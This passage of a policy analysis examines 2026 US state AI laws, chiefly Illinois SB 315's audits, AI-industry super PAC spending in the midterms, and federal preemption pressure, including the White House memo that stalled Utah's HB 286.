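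Illinois law gives auditors a right to the material they need and bars developers from making payment depend on a favourable result. But a developer can still choose a different auditor the next year, which gives the current one a reason not to be too harsh. Kalkar and colleagues want companies to pay for evaluations without deciding who evaluates them, which the Illinois law doesn't require.

A second problem is that evaluations go out of date. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to a particular version and use of a system, and that a new version needs another review. SB 315's yearly audit checks a company's procedures, so a model could be released and replaced between two audits without any auditor testing it. The law requires developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments for new models, but the developers write those summaries themselves.

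The researchers also think states concentrate too much on catastrophes. A model may need outside evaluation when an employer uses it to screen job applicants, even if it needs none when an employee uses it to draft emails. Colorado and California had just removed discrimination testing from their automated-decision bills, so this gap in oversight is real. Evaluating each use would be harder than auditing a few large developers, because each employer, bank or hospital might use a model differently. Kalkar and colleagues accept that many uses don't justify the cost.

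In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their laboratories with access similar to employees'. This could solve much of the access problem. But Kalkar and colleagues warn that evaluators who work on a company's terms may come to share its view of which risks matter. They also report that disputes over publishing the findings have already begun.

### Why audits passed in 2026

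New evidence explains part of the change. While SB 315 was before the legislature, it was known that Anthropic had announced its Mythos model was too powerful to release to the public, and Didech cited Mythos in support of the law. Wisor's evidence about biological weapons was less new. California's expert panel had cited similar warnings before legislators there removed the audits from SB 53, so such warnings alone can't explain why Illinois kept audits.

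At the signing in July, Didech also mentioned a mass shooting inspired by AI and an attack on a water utility carried out with AI systems. Because these remarks came after the vote, they are weaker evidence of why the bill passed than reasons given beforehand, although legislators may have known about the incidents in May. The break-ins by AI agents that alarmed Newsom and others that summer came too late to affect the vote in either house. They could have helped SB 813, which California enacted in September, but that bill was already more than a year old.

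Public support probably made it safe for legislators to vote for SB 315, but it doesn't explain why the audits survived in 2026. In a Quinnipiac University poll that year, cited by Kalkar and colleagues, 86% of Americans favoured requiring independent safety standards for AI developers, even if this slowed development. Fathom, which was promoting IVOs, found in a 2025 poll that 67% had a positive impression of them. But support for AI safety rules had also been high in the polls that campaigners cited in California in 2024 and New York in 2025, and governors still vetoed the California bill and weakened the New York one.

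The earlier laws made SB 315 easier to pass. Developers already had to publish safety frameworks in California and would soon have to do so in New York, so Illinois added little except the audit. A single audit could also cover a company's operations nationwide. Kudon complained that Illinois had broken an understanding that all three states would follow the same framework, but OpenAI and Anthropic evidently found this difference acceptable.

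SB 315's route through the legislature may also have helped it keep its audits. SB 53 lost its audits around the time it came off California's appropriations suspense file. LegiScan shows no appropriations committee hearing for SB 315, and only ten days passed between its first full text and the Senate's vote. TechNet had time to testify, but opponents had much less time to organise than in California.

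Company support best explains both the timing and the contrast with California. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed SB 315 before either house voted, while no large developer had publicly defended the audits in California's SB 53. The 19 May concessions probably helped keep that support by giving developers another year and more control over what auditors could copy and what the state could read.

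## Campaign money and the threat of federal preemption

Legislators who took up AI bills in 2026 also faced pressure from outside their statehouses. Super PACs were ready to spend millions against candidates they disliked, and the federal government was threatening to sue states, withhold money from them, or override ("preempt") their laws. The two pressures are connected because one of the main things the largest AI super PACs disagree about is when Congress should preempt state AI laws.

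### Who gave the money

Leading the Future, the first big AI super PAC, launched in August 2025 with money from OpenAI president Greg Brockman and investors in the company, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Marc Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz is another donor. The group says it supports AI regulation but wants Congress to take the lead.

A rival network, Public First, started a few months later under Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman. It also wants federal rules, but doesn't want them to replace state laws until the federal rules are strong enough (Janssen 2026, *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*). Anthropic gave the network $20 million in February 2026, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million. Carson said the network had already raised $30 million from non-governmental organisations.

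Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the non-profit it funded from spending the money on elections. This condition probably matters less than it seems to, because the group can use Anthropic's money for its other work and spend more of its other donations on campaigns.

Meta put $65 million into four super PACs of its own. Two of them refunded Meta $25 million in July and August, according to Anastasakos (2026), in *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*, which summarises reporting by *The New York Times*. Meta called the refunds "adjustments" and didn't explain them. Brockman reportedly cancelled a planned $25 million gift to Leading the Future.

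| Group | Main donors | Known sums | What it wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | OpenAI's president and investors in OpenAI | $34 million still in hand in late October 2026 | A national framework set by Congress |
| Public First | Anthropic, its chief executive and non-profits | At least $50 million raised by June 2026 | Federal rules that don't displace state laws too early |
| Meta's committees | Meta | $65 million committed, $25 million refunded | Candidates friendly to AI |
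| California Leads | Mostly Meta and Google | $17 million spent on California legislative races | Moderate Democrats |
| Grow California | Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire, and Tim Draper, a venture investor | $24 million spent on California legislative races | Moderate Democrats |

According to the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), AI companies, their leaders and their investors gave more than $180 million before the midterms. The Center wants much stricter limits on political money. Its total counts gifts rather than spending, includes gifts to groups that don't disclose their donors, and adds Anthropic's money to that of OpenAI's leaders, so it doesn't measure how much the industry spent against regulation. Jenkins (2026) reports in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* that, by August, AI super PACs had raised $107 million and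 spent $55.5 million on federal races.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, who carried New York's RAISE Act in the Assembly, ran for Congress in Manhattan in 2026. Leading the Future announced in November 2025 that it would oppose him, a month before Governor Hochul signed the act. It had spent $7.6 million against him by mid-June, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). Groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent more than $10 million supporting him, and Larsen, who has invested in Anthropic, had pledged about $3.5 million.

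Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member (CBS News, *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12*, 2026). His supporters seem to have outspent his opponents and the field was crowded, so the result doesn't show that Leading the Future's advertisements beat him. The money on his side may have hurt him, because his rivals used it to call him a pawn. One of them, Jack Schlossberg, told Bores he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic".

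By Sledge's count, the two super PAC networks spent $21.3 million for or against Bores, or 42% of their total spending on congressional primaries. Leading the Future told Janssen that Anthropic's allies alone had spent $21 million on Bores, through five super PACs. That figure may include groups outside Public First's network, but Leading the Future also had a reason to overstate its opponents' spending.

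The seat still went to a supporter of AI regulation, since Lasher had also backed the RAISE Act. "We win either way," Carson said before the vote. The campaign makes more sense as a warning to other politicians. Leading the Future had opposed the original RAISE Act but accepted the amended version, and it kept attacking Bores after the amendments had removed most of what it disliked. Alyssa Cass, who worked on Bores's campaign, said the donors wanted to show members of Congress that trying to regulate them meant "complete political destruction". Leading the Future said any claim that it opposed regulation was "flat wrong".

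### Who won in November

CalMatters' *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races* (2026) reports that Silicon Valley companies and investors spent at least $50 million on California's legislative races, mostly to help moderate Democrats beat more progressive ones with union support. Almost all of their favoured candidates won. Grow California and California Leads accounted for 30% of all independent spending on those races.

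In Assembly District 67, for example, the labour leader Ada Briceño was ahead of her closest Democratic rival, Mark Pulido, in her own campaign's polling. Special interest groups then spent $9.2 million attacking her and promoting him, with most of the money coming from Airbnb, Meta, Google and Larsen. Two local card rooms spent $500,000 supporting Briceño. Pulido won the seat, and Briceño blames the money. She may well be right given the large difference in spending, though the poll lead was from her own campaign.

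Super PAC spending didn't always succeed. Jackie Elward, a progressive with union support, won Assembly District 12 even though a super PAC funded by two Silicon Valley billionaires spent nearly $4 million on her Democratic opponent. KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* adds that the super PACs mostly won by backing Democrats in safely Democratic districts. A Democrat would have won most of those seats anyway, but the money could still decide which one.

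These results are weak evidence of what voters or donors wanted on AI. Airbnb has no obvious stake in laws on frontier models. Larsen paid to help the author of the RAISE Act in New York while backing the same kind of Democrat in California as Meta and Google did. The results may have a larger effect on bills about automated decisions, because unions have been the strongest supporters of those bills in California and union-backed candidates lost many of these contests. The new legislature's votes in 2027 will be the first test of that effect.

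The industry did much worse in congressional races. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election, and the side backed by cryptocurrency or AI super PACs had lost nine. Most of the money spent on the losing side came from the cryptocurrency industry, which spent more than $64 million on Ohio's Senate race alone. AI groups' largest general-election expense was about $4.1 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who also lost.

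Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. But Public First also had losses. It had spent $960,000 in an Alabama House primary to help a Republican who then lost in November. Its best result was in Colorado, where it opposed a sitting Republican and the seat went to Manny Rutinel, who had been one of the House sponsors of the state's 2024 automated-decision act.

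By then the AI super PACs had mostly withdrawn from close races. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general elections. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which campaigns against corporate money in politics, thinks the companies underestimated how much the public hated data centres and the threat to jobs. Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) also gives anger over data centres as a reason for Democratic victories. Leading the Future may simply have been saving money for the next Congress. It had spent only $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and still had $34 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

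### Did the spending change any bills?

The effect of a super PAC's threat is harder to observe than an election result, because a bill that a legislator decides not to introduce leaves no record. The best evidence would be a case in which a legislator supported an AI bill, learned that a super PAC might attack them, and then dropped or weakened the bill for no other apparent reason.

No legislator appears to have said publicly that super PAC money changed their own conduct on an AI bill, though few politicians would admit to it. Bores warned that the spending against him would deter other lawmakers. He may have been right, but he was predicting other people's behaviour during a campaign that benefited from the warning. The closest evidence is the anonymous claim that the ads against Bores frightened Governor Hochul into rewriting the RAISE Act, and the dates fit that claim poorly.

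The timing of other laws suggests that the threat did not deter legislators generally. The Illinois House passed SB 315 with no votes against on 27 May, when the campaign against Bores was well under way. Governor Pritzker signed it two weeks after Bores lost. California enacted SB 813 and SB 947 in September.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, so Illinois legislators had little reason to fear a super PAC funded by OpenAI's president or one funded by Anthropic. Sponsoring a bill that every large developer opposed would be riskier. There were few such bills in 2026, possibly because the campaign money deterred legislators, because they had already scaled back their proposals after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, or because they thought modest bills were better.

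The money also helped some supporters of regulation. Larsen said he got involved in the Bores race because of "OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates". A state legislator who wants to regulate AI can now expect attacks from one group of donors and help from another. This was much less true when Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. Bores told Sledge that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI", but he lost the race.

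### How the threat of preemption grew

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it. Congress can say explicitly which state laws it is displacing, or leave the courts to decide. A president can't repeal a state law by order, and a federal agency can displace one only if Congress has given it that power.

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had asked Congress to drop this moratorium, and 17 Republican governors later did the same. More than a hundred organisations, including a few university research centres, signed a joint letter against it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

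*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republicans in Congress were circulating new preemption language by November. When that didn't pass either, President Trump acted without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes what followed.

| Date | Federal move | Could it displace state law by itself? |
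|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 creates a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, and makes states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money | No. The task force has to win in court |
| 20 March 2026 | The White House publishes a framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | No. It is a recommendation |
| 4 June 2026 | Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, release a draft bill with three years of preemption | Only if Congress passed it |
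| 1 July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) seeks comments on a statement that federal law can displace laws like Colorado's 2024 act | Doubtful |

EPIC, the privacy group that had welcomed Virginia's veto, opposed the administration at each stage. Its director, Alan Butler, wrote that the president had no authority to "eliminate" state laws, and EPIC told the FTC that the agency had no authority to preempt them. EPIC was right about the president. The FTC said only that a state law was "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts" with federal rules, and a court would have to decide whether any conflict existed.

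An unlawful threat can still be effective, because even a state that expects to win in court may not want to lose broadband money or pay for years of litigation. For example, the Justice Department joined the litigation over Colorado's original act, and legislators replaced the act before any court had made a final decision, though mostly for other reasons.

The June draft, called the Great American AI Act, offered more in return for preempting state laws than the 2025 moratorium had. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes a 269-page bill that would have required audits of the leading developers twice a year. The Tech Times headline overstates the bill's reach, because GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that the preemption covered only laws on the development of AI. House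 Democrats still rejected the draft within hours. A safety group objected that it did too little about "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Congress passed nothing on the subject before the midterms. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a fairly weak one on electricity costs. That month, the president persuaded the heads of several large technology companies to sign a voluntary accord on safeguards, which he called "morally binding".

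The leading bill is now the FRONTIER Act, also from Obernolte and Trahan. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the frontier-model laws in California, New York and Illinois. The bill would leave most rules for organisations that use AI in place, so Colorado's new act would probably survive largely intact.

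In November Trahan called for changing the bill to "floor preemption", under which federal law sets a minimum and states may go further. Illinois could then probably keep its audits if someone decides that its law protects people better than the federal one. The bill's supporters haven't settled who would decide.

### One sentence to Utah

The clearest case of federal intervention in a state bill came from Utah, a Republican state, where Republican Representative Doug Fiefia proposed HB 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act. The bill would have required frontier developers to publish safety and child-protection plans, and would have protected employees who reported dangers. *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026), an opinion article in the conservative Washington Examiner, defended it as a measured bill that created no new agency and gave private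 citizens no right to sue.

Utah's HB 286 won unanimous support in committee, according to PYMNTS. Then, on 12 February 2026, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent the Utah Senate majority leader a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), saying the administration was "categorically opposed" to the bill and calling it "unfixable". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) made the memo public three days later.

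Within days, House Majority Leader Casey Snider moved to "circle" the bill, or set it aside (Utah Public Radio, 2026). It never received a final vote.

The timing strongly suggests that White House pressure stopped the bill, which was advancing until the White House made a specific demand and then stalled almost at once. White House officials had also talked to Fiefia several times in the preceding weeks and told him that no changes would make the bill acceptable, according to Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*. Snider may have had other reasons, such as the many bills competing for time near the end of a short session, or private objections from companies. But Fiefia told NPR that the bill didn't get a vote because the administration intervened.

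The memo contained no argument against the bill, so something other than argument stopped it. Senator Michael McKell, who carried the bill in the Utah Senate, told KUER (2026) that the White House had raised national security concerns, but he didn't explain them when asked. The opposition also fit poorly with the administration's own policy, because Trump's executive order had listed child safety as an exception to the preemption it sought, and HB 286 was partly about child safety.

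News From The States reported that other Utah bills on chatbots and deepfakes kept moving while HB 286 was blocked, so the White House was evidently not trying to stop every state AI law. It objected to HB 286, which would have put duties on the developers of the most powerful models, even though those duties were no heavier than the ones California and New York had already enacted.

### The patchwork argument

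Federal officials and companies usually defend preemption by pointing to the cost of complying with different state laws. If fifty states each define a frontier model differently and set different deadlines for reporting accidents, a company has to track and follow all of those rules. This burden, they argue, falls hardest on small companies, which have fewer lawyers. According to NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026), the president has repeatedly attacked this "patchwork". Trade associations had been making the same argument in California, Connecticut and New York for years.

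The argument has some merit. The frontier-model laws in California, New York and Illinois already differ on reporting deadlines and audits, and more states could add their own variations. The federal government also knows more than any state about biological weapons and foreign intelligence services, both of which matter a great deal for frontier models.

That argument is weak, however, against the frontier-model bills that states have passed. The three laws share most of their definitions and put their main duties only on very large companies. Utah's bill closely resembled New York's act, so it would have added little variation.

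The argument is much stronger for automated-decision laws, which apply to thousands of ordinary businesses and differ more from one another. But the FRONTIER Act would leave most of those laws in place.

Opponents of a state bill can also use the patchwork argument when no federal standard exists. Brown and colleagues describe the industry as "essentially unregulated at the federal level", so the choice is then between state rules and almost no rules. A company that wanted uniform rules could ask states to copy one another, which is what lobbyists in New York asked for and largely got. Asking for a ban on state laws before Congress has written a national law suggests that the aim is fewer rules, although some companies may sincerely think that Congress won't act while states can pass their own laws.

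### Bills that passed anyway

| Bill | Federal pressure | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Utah HB 286 (2026) | A White House memo against the bill, and talks with its author | No final vote |
| Colorado SB 24-205 (2024) | A Justice Department challenge | Replaced in May 2026 with a much lighter law |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | The executive order, signed eight days before the act | Signed, with a stricter text than the governor had first offered |
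| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | The order's general threat | Passed with audits that no other state requires |
| California SB 813 and SB 947 (2026) | The order's general threat | Signed |

The obvious difference between the states is party. Republican leaders in Utah had reasons to avoid a fight with a Republican president, who could withhold favours or support a challenger. Democratic governors could gain from such a fight, and both Hochul and Pritzker publicly criticised Washington over AI. Colorado is a partial exception because Democrats there weakened their law, though Governor Polis had wanted to weaken it since 2024.

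The pressure on Utah was also far more specific. Under a general order, legislators have to guess whether the Justice Department will act against their law, but with a memo about one bill, their leaders know exactly what the White House wants. Only one such memo is well documented, so it is hard to know whether the legislature's party or the directness of the pressure mattered more. A similar memo to a Democratic legislature would probably have helped the bill.

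### Resistance

Some officials and campaigners, including Republicans, resisted the pressure. Governor Spencer Cox of Utah said that states should take the lead. ParentsRISE!, a group of parents who campaign for online safety, wrote to him and to legislative leaders that HB 286 was "the bare minimum" and that the White House had offered no specific objection. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) accused Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, of giving "amnesty to Big Tech". ARI's president, Brad Carson, publicly attacked preemption while also running Public First and raising money to elect preemption's opponents.

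Scientists were much less prominent in the debate over Utah's bill than they had been on SB 1047. The public argument was about who had the right to make the rules, and computer scientists have no special authority on that question. Evidence about what frontier models can do might have mattered more if the White House had given a technical reason for its position.

None of these replies revived HB 286, and the wider effect on states is disputed. The Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (June 2026) described states as increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning. By Brennen's count, though, states had enacted slightly fewer AI laws by July 2026 than a year earlier. Both can be true, because the 2026 laws include the strictest yet on frontier models. The small drop may also be unrelated to federal pressure, since Colorado's difficulties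 had already made broad laws on discrimination look unattractive.

Resistance seems to have had more effect on Congress. A ten-year ban with no federal rules failed in 2025. The sponsors of the June 2026 draft offered a three-year ban with federal audits. Sixteen days after Democrats won the House, Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand, so the election probably did more than any state's defiance to change what a preemption bill could contain. But SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 had given Democrats state laws to defend. Before those laws, no state required frontier developers to publish safety plans or pay for audits.
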